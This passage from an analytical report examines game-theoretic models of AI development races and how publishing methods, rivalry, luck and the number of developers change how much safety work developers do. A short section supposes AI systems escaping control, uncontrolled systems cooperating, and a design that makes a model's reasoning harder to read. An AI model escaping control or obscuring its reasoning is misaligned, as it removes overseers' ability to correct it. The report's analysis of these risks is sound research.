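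Publication could also change enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention "sharing technologies or discoveries" as a way to make teams less hostile, which lowers the risk. The leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, so shrinking the gap lowers safety and reducing enmity raises it. If sharing cuts the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 and enmity from 0.8 to 0.4, safety stays at 0.5. Sharing makes the leader less safe only if it shrinks the gap by a larger proportion than it shrinks enmity. Nobody has measured either for real developers.

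The case of the developer with a nine-month lead and six months of safety work shows how much enmity (e) matters. Suppose that half of the safety work gives half of the protection, and that all six months give total safety. A nine-month lead is then a gap of 1.5 (nine months divided by six), and the developer is totally safe whatever the value of e. If publication cuts the lead to four months, the gap falls to 0.67. With e at 1, the developer then does only four months of the safety work, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent.

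With e at 0.5, the developer still does all six months of safety work, although its lead is only four months. The rival could overtake it only by doing less than two months of safety work, which would give the rival at most a one in three chance of success, worth 0.33. Letting the careful leader win is worth 0.5 to the rival. Under the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues, the rival spends three months on safety, and the leader finishes a month ahead. So a leader can spend longer on safety than the length of its lead, provided that its rival also fears disaster and both know their positions in the race.

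Gan models the sharing of findings directly and reaches the opposite conclusion from the smaller-gap inference. If every company published all its findings immediately, they would all work from a shared frontier. No company could get ahead by doing more research, and each would bear all the danger that its research added, because its discoveries would make everyone's systems more capable. Three companies that would otherwise race through takeoff in 18 months would take 69 months, the same as under a common rule that served their joint interests.

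In Gan's version of complete openness, the gap between the companies is also zero, but they are careful because nothing a company does puts it ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is level with its rival can still get ahead by cutting safety. Real publication is somewhere between the two. Gan notes that releases come with a lag and that companies keep some research private. Such releases may bring rivals closer while leaving them plenty of ways to get ahead, which is the dangerous combination in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

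### How much rests on the assumptions

The percentages are useful for comparing situations but are not forecasts, because the model defines safety so that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Someone who thinks a careless developer would probably avoid disaster can still use them for that comparison.

The model assumes that the slightest edge wins the race outright and that only the winner can cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax both assumptions, and the first greatly affects whether public information is dangerous. Because of the second, the model misses a danger when the gap between developers is large. A developer that is far behind may gamble because it has no other chance of winning, and in reality its gamble could hurt everyone even if it loses the race.

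*Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when countries deploy risky technologies before they have learned to make them safe, and it focuses more on the competitor that is behind. When the competitors are moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same research, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. If that is right, close races between bitter rivals are less dangerous than uneven ones.

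Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar split in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A lead makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When the two are nearly level, racing dominates, as in the older model, unless they think a catastrophe would be bad enough to make pausing worthwhile. If they think it would be somewhat less bad than that, there are cases where both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race. With a larger gap, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races for a small chance to overtake.

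In the model, precautions also lower a team's score by the same amount at every level of safety, down to zero. In practice, some safety work brings in enough revenue to cover its cost, because customers want reliable products. Suppose a team could reach a safety level of 0.6 without lowering its score. Two evenly matched teams would then stop cutting at 0.6, because going lower wouldn't make them any faster, and the risk would be 40 per cent instead of 100. A close race would still be worse than an uneven one, but by much less. A team can also lose income if it is caught working unsafely. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Others may discover a team's unsafe work and stop using its product, and the team then earns nothing from it.

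Finally, each team chooses its level of safety only once. In repeated races, like that one and the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, teams can react to what the others have done. In the latter, both racing and pacing can be equilibria at intermediate levels of danger.

### People in a laboratory race

Domingos and Han tested how people choose between safe and unsafe development in the two-player race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Participants could see their opponent's previous choice, earnings, risk and progress, so capabilities were public. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

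Both hypotheses that Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and participants' scores on a separate test of risk appetite didn't predict their choices. The interesting results come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. Among participants who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. This fits how Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching an equilibrium in practice, with each repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to the others.

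The evidence on position is weaker. When both participants had just played safe, each step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another, so the effect could easily be due to chance. For participants who had just played unsafe themselves, being further ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe play.

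Participants who were ahead tended to take fewer risks as their lead grew, as the model predicts. Those who were behind don't fit the model as well. They tended to take more risks the further behind they were, whereas in the model a second team that is further behind is more careful, because its safety is a fixed fraction of the leader's. In the experiment, unlike in the model, a setback hurt only the person who took the risk, so participants didn't have to worry about an opponent's recklessness. The analysis also fits one straight line from far behind to far ahead, so it can't show whether people take the most risk when they are level.

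## When knowing a rival's position calms a race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with an edge always wins, however small that edge is. In a real race, a stronger team can still lose because its approach fails or a weaker rival finds a better one. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, rebuilt the model to include luck. In their version, when luck plays a large enough part, teams that can see each other's progress are safer than teams that know only their own, even when they are bitter rivals.

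### An edge that helps but doesn't decide

The article is about two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with advanced AI as one example. Most of the earlier model stays, including the upper limit on capability (µ), the safety level (s) and enmity (e). A team's score, its capability minus s, is now called its performance. The new part is the contest function, which turns a difference in performance into a chance of winning:

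chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × (A's performance − B's performance)))

Here exp(y) means 2.718 raised to the power y, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each developer wins half the time, whoever is ahead. If A is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52.5 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73.1 per cent when m is 10, and almost always when m is 100. Roussel and colleagues use the same curve, with a measure of technological uncertainty that equals 1/m.

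Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology is a further version of an existing one.

Suppose both teams know both capabilities. Let P be a team's chance of winning, s its safety and t its rival's safety. If the team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by m × P × (1 − P) × d. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)t to it. The cut also costs it P × d, because its system is more likely to fail in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

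m × (1 − P) × [s − (1 − e)t] = 1.

For two equally capable teams, P is 0.5 and s equals t, so s = 2 ÷ (m × e), capped at 1, which is total safety. When e is 0.5, both teams are totally safe up to m = 4, but their safety falls to 0.8 at m = 5 and 0.4 at m = 10. In the earlier model, two such teams take no precautions at all. Safety here depends only on the product of m and e, so halving enmity has the same effect as halving decisiveness.

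The earlier model is the case where m is infinite. As m grows, the leader's chance of winning approaches 1, so the laggard's balance holds only if t approaches (1 − e)s. The leader needs only a tiny edge in performance, so it uses the rest of its advantage for safety, and s − t approaches the gap in capability. Combining these limits gives e × s = gap, or s = gap ÷ e, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues found.

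### Good news and bad news about a rival

Telling teams where they stand makes them compete less if they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they are close. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams that know the gap between them, calculated from the balance above with e = 0.5.

| Gap in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | m infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 51% | 60% |
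| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 0% |

When m is infinite, the outcome depends only on the gap between the teams. When m is 5, the risk is only 20 per cent even if the teams get the worst news, which is that they are level. The bottom row shows a drawback of luck. At m = 10, the laggard wins 16 per cent of the time, with a safety level of 0.57 compared with the leader's 0.91. In the earlier model, the laggard never wins.

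Emery-Xu and colleagues compared teams that know both capabilities (public information) with teams that know only their own (private information) to find out which effect is larger overall. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. The difference disappears as m approaches 0 because everyone chooses total safety. Teams that know neither capability are always at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

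As in the earlier model, the danger comes mostly from close races when information is public and from weak teams when it is private. Increasing the role of luck quickly weakens the temptation to cut safety in a close race. But at first it hardly changes a weak team's chance of winning, so weak teams become careful more slowly.

The threshold of 6 applies only to this example. When m is infinite, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5 per cent here for both public and private information. Public information is therefore worse there only in races that are very decisive but still involve some luck. If capabilities vary more, public information is worse even without luck, as in the earlier example with µ at 2 and e at 1.

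### Who calms down

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge prevents weak laggards from cutting corners when a race isn't very decisive. Their payoffs support this for moderate rivals, but much less for bitter ones. With e at 0.5 and m at 10, a laggard's safety rises from 0.40 when the teams are level to 0.57 when it is 0.5 behind. With e at 0.9, it hardly moves:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning |
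|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 10% |

A trailing developer that places very little value on a rival's safe win will take risks with safety no matter how far behind it is. The race still becomes much safer as the gap grows, but only because the leader becomes careful and the trailing developer seldom wins.

The article illustrates the two effects with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that real evidence of a large Soviet lead might have prevented this race.

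The case fits the model only partly. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so nearly all of its build-up came after it knew it was well ahead. Under the model, that knowledge should have calmed the race. The case does show that a rival's claims about its own progress are not the same as knowledge of that progress, whereas the model assumes that public information is true and that everyone believes it.

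The space race is the article's example of a close race that public information intensified. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The article's example of a large and public gap is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they had little prospect of catching up with the nuclear powers and chose not to try.

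The article uses South Africa's secret nuclear programme to argue that hiding a close race can keep it calm, but the example is weak. South Africa built six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, but the rivals the article names, the two superpowers, were so far ahead that South Africa was not in a close race with them. All these cases also concern how hard states competed, and they give little evidence of how much safety work anyone skipped.

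### When the loser's system can also do harm

In the earlier model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption too, since developers test systems along the way and a losing team's test can go wrong. They define overall safety as

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

where γ (gamma) runs from 1, when only the winner matters, down to 0.5, when both matter equally. In their simulations, the risk rises as γ falls, for two reasons.

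The first is a selection effect. The loser is usually the less capable team, and less capable teams tend to take fewer precautions. When the gap is 1 in the table above, the leader's safety is 0.99 and the laggard's is 0.21. The risk is about 9 per cent if only the winner's safety matters, but it would be 40 per cent if both teams' safety mattered equally and neither changed its behaviour. The low risk at a large gap therefore depends heavily on the laggard's system being harmless.

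When teams know only their own capability, the weakest become more careful, as long as e is below 1, because their safety affects the outcome even when they lose. Moderately capable teams become the most reckless, and they win more often than the weakest.

The other reason is free-riding, which the article calls a public-good effect. A team that takes precautions gets less of the benefit when overall safety also depends on its rival. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, their safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless it was already higher than total safety required. With e at 0.9, this factor is 0.775 when γ is 0.75 and 0.55 when γ is 0.5. For µ = 1.44 and infinite m, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44 as γ goes from 1 to 0.5, and the risk rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

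Free-riding depends on enmity, e. If e is 0, the factor is 1 for any value of γ, because a team that values a rival's safe win as highly as its own gets the full benefit of its precautions either way.

### How decisive the race at the frontier is

The top-scoring model changes often. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

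The leading company changes much less often than the leading model, because a company can replace its own best model and keep its lead. In Epoch AI's table, seven models in turn had the top score between August 2025 and June 2026, and six of them were OpenAI's. The other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for 23 days.

The leading companies are close, though. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a different index, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

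The pattern is different again for countries. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

None of this measures m directly. Two equally capable teams that take equal precautions each win half the time whether m is 1 or 1,000, so frequent changes of leader may show only that the teams are close. Companies also release models on different dates, so two equally capable companies will take turns in first place. Estimating m would require knowing how large a developer's advantage was at one point and how often developers with such an advantage finished first. The race in the theoretical model also ends with one winner, whereas an index of released AI models has no finish line.

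If full precautions take six months, as in the earlier example, a decisiveness (m) of 6 means that luck typically shifts the two developers' relative finishing times by just under two months. A developer level with its rival would then raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent by skipping a tenth of the safety work, or about 18 days. If skipping those 18 days would actually raise the chance by less, m is below 6.

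The evidence on m is mixed. The gap between American and Chinese models has changed by as much as ten months. If most of that change was unpredictable, luck plays a large part and m is low. But most of the models at the top of Epoch AI's table are numbered updates to the same OpenAI series, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high for that kind of technology.

What developers believe about m also matters, because they choose their precautions based on that belief. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous. A developer that is sure a little more speed will win has more reason to cut corners, even if the outcome depends mostly on luck.

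Better information about rivals' positions could make the race between the United States and China safer but the race among the leading American companies more dangerous. For the American companies, it would mostly confirm that the race is close, which is dangerous if m is high but does little harm if m is low. Between the United States and China, it would more often confirm a gap of several months, which should calm at least the leader.

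### Why the result doesn't cover published methods

As in the earlier model, the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues compare differ only in what the teams know. Their result therefore supports openness about capabilities in races that aren't too decisive. It doesn't support openness about methods, because that can also bring the teams closer in capability.

Publishing methods can greatly increase the risk of disaster by shortening the leader's lead, even if the developers learn nothing new about each other's positions. Suppose that each developer knows the other's position, full precautions take six months, e is 0.9 and m is 6. A leader nine months ahead takes full precautions, and the risk of disaster is about 1 per cent. If publishing its methods cuts the lead to four months, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.76. The laggard chooses a level of 0.29 and wins 23 per cent of the time,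 so the risk rises to about 35 per cent.

If m is 2, the same loss of lead raises the risk only from about 3 to 6 per cent. A race that depends mostly on luck is fairly safe with either lead, so publishing methods reduces safety less. But nobody has shown that the frontier race depends that much on luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest agreements in which laggards receive technology or other compensation in return for not racing, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Under such an agreement, the leader can choose what to share and can stop if the laggard starts racing. A developer that publishes its methods gives them to every laggard without getting any promise not to race.

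## What happens when more developers can reach the frontier

Publishing a leader's methods also helps laggards get closer to the leader, and it may give companies a realistic chance of competing when they had none before. Most of the calculations so far assume a fixed number of developers, so they leave out these newcomers.

### From a published recipe to a new competitor

To reach the frontier, a developer needs methods, computing power, data and people who know how to use them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a similar list for states, whose AI abilities depend on experienced engineers, powerful hardware and large datasets as well as algorithms. Publishing methods supplies only one of these, so it mostly helps developers who already have the others reach the frontier.

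A company might have plenty of chips and a good team, but be a year behind the leader because nobody there knows how the leader teaches its models to reason. If the leader publishes its method, the company can skip most of the failed experiments and start training. A university group would learn just as much from the method, but it can't pay for the training run.

Getting training data is a smaller obstacle for newcomers than it seems, because they can start from large open collections, as Instella-MoE's developers did. Unlike OpenAI, they have no earlier models of their own to generate synthetic data, but they can use another developer's model, such as an open-weight one.

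Skill is harder to acquire. Bostrom points out that companies do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the ability to use what others discover. A company that has never trained a large model will probably struggle to follow a published recipe, although code and training logs help more than a paper.

Open weights let people use a model without training one. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, so anyone with enough hardware can run a system roughly as good as the best closed models of four or five months ago. They still aren't frontier developers, because they would have to train a better model to overtake the leader. The weights help with this indirectly, since a strong model can write code and generate training data for the next one. Still, the lag is a better measure of access to near-frontier AI than of the ability to advance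 it.

Bostrom expected computing power to matter more once everyone has the same algorithms. Computing power roughly follows wealth, and governments can control it to some extent, so on this view the newcomers would be large companies and states. He also considered a case that favours small groups, in which the world has more than enough computing power and only one idea is missing. As in the earlier example with five key ideas, publication then removes most of a large group's advantage, and a hundred small groups would together have about the same chance as one group a hundred times the size of each. Training a frontier model currently takes so much computing power that large newcomers seem more likely.

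### The least cautious developer

If enough developers are close to the frontier, Bostrom expected at least one of them to be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose that each has a probability p of being willing, independently of the others. With n developers, the probability that at least one is willing is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5 per cent, this is about 14 per cent with three developers, 40 per cent with ten and 64 per cent with twenty, even though no developer has become less careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, extra teams usually add risk because they narrow the gap between the top two.

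The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the result depends just as much on the assumption that developers' choices are independent. They may not be, because developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same evidence and often face the same laws. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the whole industry becomes complacent. If it does, each developer has a 50 per cent chance of being willing, and if it doesn't, none is willing. Each developer's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one is willing is now about 9 per cent with three developers and 10 per cent with ten, so the extra seven developers make little difference.

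Once one developer has gone ahead, others may decide that their own caution achieves nothing, so the number who end up cutting safety could be much larger than the number willing to at the start. The formula gives only the chance that at least one is willing at the start. Bostrom adds that having more developers makes it harder for all of them to agree on restraint.

Newcomers may also differ from established developers. If three established developers each have a 5 per cent chance of being willing and seven newcomers each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of the ten is willing rises to 59 per cent. A newcomer could instead be more careful than the established developers, as a publicly funded project might be.

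Finally, a developer willing to skip safeguards may pose little danger if it is far behind. If it is two years behind a careful leader, it will probably never build the dangerous system first. Publishing methods makes such a developer more dangerous by giving it a chance to do so.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, works out when a laggard would take such a risk. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. In every period it also chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches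 level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is enmity.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can deploy only a version that it doesn't fully understand. Each attempt has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 86 per cent chance of doing neither. If the laggard is otherwise sure to lose, waiting is worth −e to it, and deploying once is worth −0.11 − 0.86e. Deploying is therefore better when e is above about 0.79. So a laggard with e at 0.9 deploys, even though it is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win.

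If the laggard catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better. The risk of disaster falls to 1 per cent per attempt, and the chance of winning rises to 13 per cent. The table shows the model's results to the end of the race, with a 1 per cent chance in each period that a state moves up a level.

| Probability that the race ends in disaster | Laggard one level behind | Laggard level with the leader |
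|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| e = 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

When e is 0.5, the laggard waits unless it catches up, and the gap makes almost no difference. When e is 0.9, the laggard gambles repeatedly while it is behind, and the race becomes about six times as dangerous.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a gap between developers is more dangerous than a tie only if enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with what it has. The leader may then also take more risk, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

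This is why a longer lead may not always improve safety. The nine-month example covered what a leader could do with its lead, but not what a rival might do in the same period. If a leader pauses for six months to finish its safety work, a bitter and capable rival has six more months to take risks. The pause still makes the leader's own system safer, but the total risk could go up. A longer lead helps most when the rival is patient, or so far behind that it gives up.

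Openness can therefore reduce risk-taking or increase it. It may let a frustrated laggard catch up with the leader, which makes it less inclined to gamble, or it may make a laggard that had no chance capable enough to gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn that the second outcome could increase risk "dramatically". That outcome also seems more common when AI methods are published, because a developer that learns the method but still lacks chips gets closer to the leader without catching up.

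The three also suspect that extra competitors make a race more dangerous when openness has brought rivals level. Two evenly matched states may both hold back because each has a good chance of being the first to master the technology. With more states in the race, each can expect to gain less by waiting. In their three-state version, a three-way tie is safest when enmity and the laggards' capability are both high, and a single leader is safest when either is fairly low. In between, having two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

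The paper is a preliminary draft, and it looks only at the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so rivals who fail to coordinate could face more risk. The high-enmity result also holds only if the laggard considers losing nearly as bad as a catastrophe, which is more plausible for hostile states than for two companies in California. But the pattern still holds when a disaster mainly hurts whoever caused it, as in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

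Helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull away could reduce the danger, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe think reducing enmity may work better than either. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that a pact of the kind Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, in which the leader shares other discoveries, can sometimes be self-enforcing because both sides do better by keeping to it.

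### Dividing the same resources among more companies

More competitors can also change the share of resources each one devotes to safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

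If the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Gan's model gives a similar result.

In the model, a firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

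In a hypothetical race, ten firms are equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Winning is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe −100, and losing without a catastrophe 0. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. If one firm drops out and the risk falls only to 39 per cent, that firm's expected payoff is −39. So it stays in, although all ten would prefer that nobody raced.

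This result is about dividing a fixed total of resources, and a newcomer with its own money and chips adds to that total. The result fits best if the newcomer has to compete with existing developers for scarce chips and engineers, which is probably close to true over a year or two. But the model doesn't estimate how many extra competitors a published method would create.

In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. Above the critical number of firms, they make it more dangerous. A published method that saves computing power is a bit like extra resources for everyone. It might improve safety in an industry with three developers, unless it also allowed enough new developers to enter that the total exceeded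 the critical number.

The effect of new competitors on safety depends on how cautious they are as well as how many there are. UChicago Harris reports that a government project putting safety ahead of speed could lead private firms to be more careful. A firm that credibly commits to caution could have the same effect.

### Whether several systems would check one another

Having several developers at the frontier could also improve safety. If one of them loses control of its system, comparable systems that are still under control might be able to contain it. When one developer is far ahead, nothing else may be strong enough to stop its system. Elon Musk made a related argument about people when he helped found OpenAI. He thought the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group had far more power than everyone else.

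Suppose each of three systems has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, independently of the others. The chance that all three escape is only 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one escapes is 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single system. Having three is safer only if the remaining systems can usually contain the one that fails. Bostrom worried that attack might be much easier than defence, for instance if making a dangerous microorganism became cheap while protecting people against it stayed very expensive. A single uncontrolled system could then cause a disaster that the others couldn't prevent.

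His main reply is that openness tends to make systems alike. Developers who use the same code and algorithms may all end up with the same flaw. Suppose the three systems in the example have a 5 per cent chance of sharing a flaw, and each also has a separate 5 per cent chance of failing. Each system is still about 10 per cent likely to fail, but the chance that all three fail rises to just over 5 per cent, roughly fifty times what it was.

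Developers already do some of this copying, as the spread of the mixture-of-experts design and the reuse of OLMo 2 show. Models that share an architecture won't necessarily misbehave in the same way, and later training could make them quite different. Copying may also spread designs that are harder to supervise. In September 2026, reports described an OpenAI design that made its Astra model's reasoning harder to read. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* sets out one worry this raised, that other developers would build such models even if OpenAI went no further.

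Similarity may also affect how developers behave before anything fails. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to race to deploy too early as their technologies become more alike. They also describe an opposite problem, in which firms hold back from entering to learn from their rivals' experiments. Published methods could therefore attract fewer early entrants than the lower barriers to entry alone would suggest.

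Bostrom concluded that openness has an unclear effect on the diversity of AI systems, because it allows more developers but makes their systems more similar. Even diverse systems might not protect people, because competing systems can interact in unexpected ways, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and several uncontrolled systems might cooperate with each other. He could imagine a workable arrangement in which AI systems with different goals competed for human customers much as companies do. But companies compete under laws that a state can enforce, and he doubted that the balance would last long without a state strong enough to enforce laws on AI systems.

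## How openness changes the reward for finishing first

Openness might also shrink the prize for finishing first, which this report has so far mostly assumed is the same whatever developers publish. A smaller prize would give developers less reason to take risks.

In a winner-take-all race, the losers get nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a race between states to be like this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

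If the winner publishes its methods, rivals with enough chips can build a similar system and sell it to the same customers, so the winner makes exceptional profits only until they catch up. Losers may also benefit without building anything. For example, they might use medicines that the winner's AI discovers, or receive part of the winner's profits under an agreement they signed beforehand.

Sharing profits and publishing methods both make the prize for finishing first smaller. Unlike sharing profits, publishing methods also shortens the lead, so it could make a race either safer or more dangerous.

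### When losing is less bad

The model by Roussel and colleagues, in which two states either pause or race, shows how much the prize matters. A state gets 1 from its own safe win, 1 − W from a rival's safe win, and −C from a catastrophe. W, the winner's advantage, is 1 in a winner-take-all race and 0 if a rival's safe win is as good for a state as its own. W plays the same role in the formulas as enmity did in the earlier models, but it also covers benefits that spill over to the loser and how quickly a win turns into military power.

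Racing carries a 15 per cent risk, so its safety level is 0.85. Suppose the states are equally capable and technological uncertainty, σ, is 0.15. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 per cent. Suppose also that C is 0, which makes a catastrophe exactly as bad as losing a winner-take-all race. Racing alone is then worth

0.73 × 0.85 + 0.27 × (1 − W),

and a joint pause is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − W) to each state.

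| What the state and its rival do | Value to the state if W = 1 | Value to the state if W = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Both race | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.27 | 0.70 |

When W is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. When W is 0.3, each state does better by pausing if its rival pauses, but still does slightly better by racing if its rival races. The states could therefore settle into either a joint pause or a race.

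With these values, a joint pause becomes an equilibrium when W falls below about 0.47, and a joint race stops being an equilibrium only when W falls below about 0.21. The numbers are illustrative. The safety level of 0.85 comes from the paper, but its charts use 0.1 and 0.2 for σ, and 1 and 0.7 for W.

A joint pause depends as much on the fear of catastrophe (C) as on the prize for finishing first (W). If C is 1, a joint pause is an equilibrium for any W up to about 0.95, so the prize hardly has to shrink. With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, equal rivals can sustain a joint pause only if C is at least 1.6. If W falls to 0.7, a C of 0.8 is enough.

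Publishing methods would also change how evenly matched the states are, which in this model can make both willing to pause. Suppose C is 0, σ is 0.15 and one state would win 80 per cent of the time if both did the same thing. The leader is willing to join a pause even if W is 1, but the laggard is willing only if W is below about 0.30. By racing, the laggard doubles its chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent, and it takes the 15 per cent risk only in the races it wins. If the states become evenly matched, both are willing to pause at any W below 0.47. Evenly matched teams are the worst case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but teams in that model can cut safety very slightly, while a state here has to choose between a full pause and a 15 per cent risk.

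### When holding back doesn't make anyone safer

A pause makes the outcome safer in that model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) looks at a later stage, in which a developer expects that if it doesn't deploy first, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system.

Let V be the value of a safe system, I the cost of deploying it, D the harm each developer suffers in a catastrophe, π the chance that the system is safe, and S the loser's share of the value. Deploying first is worth

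(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and letting the rival deploy is worth SπV − (1 − π)D. The term for catastrophe is the same in both, so it has no effect on the choice. The developer does better by going first whenever V is greater than I ÷ [π(1 − 2S)].

If π is 0.8, I is 1, D is 10 and the loser gets nothing, a developer deploys as soon as V passes 1.25, though deploying makes it worse off on average until V reaches 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", which widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse. If the loser gets 40 per cent of the value, the developer waits until V reaches 6.25, which is also where deploying breaks even on average. If the loser gets half, neither developer gains anything by going first.

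This explains why a worse catastrophe makes a pause easier in the model by Roussel and colleagues but doesn't deter any developer in this one. In their model, a state that pauses makes the world safer, but here a developer that waits faces the same danger from its rival. A smaller prize reduces the pressure to race in both models.

Tan proposes a treaty under which the winner hands over part of its gains. Published methods might have the same effect if they let the loser earn a similar share from its own system, but that is an inference, because the model doesn't include publication.

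Sharing the prize also doesn't stop a developer from hurrying if it thinks its rival is careless. Suppose the developer thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With the other numbers as before, going first lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by 1, which covers the whole cost of deploying. It would hurry even if the loser got half the prize.

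### Whether the first to advanced AI would dominate

How large W is for states depends partly on whether the first to build advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Supporters of a race assume it would.

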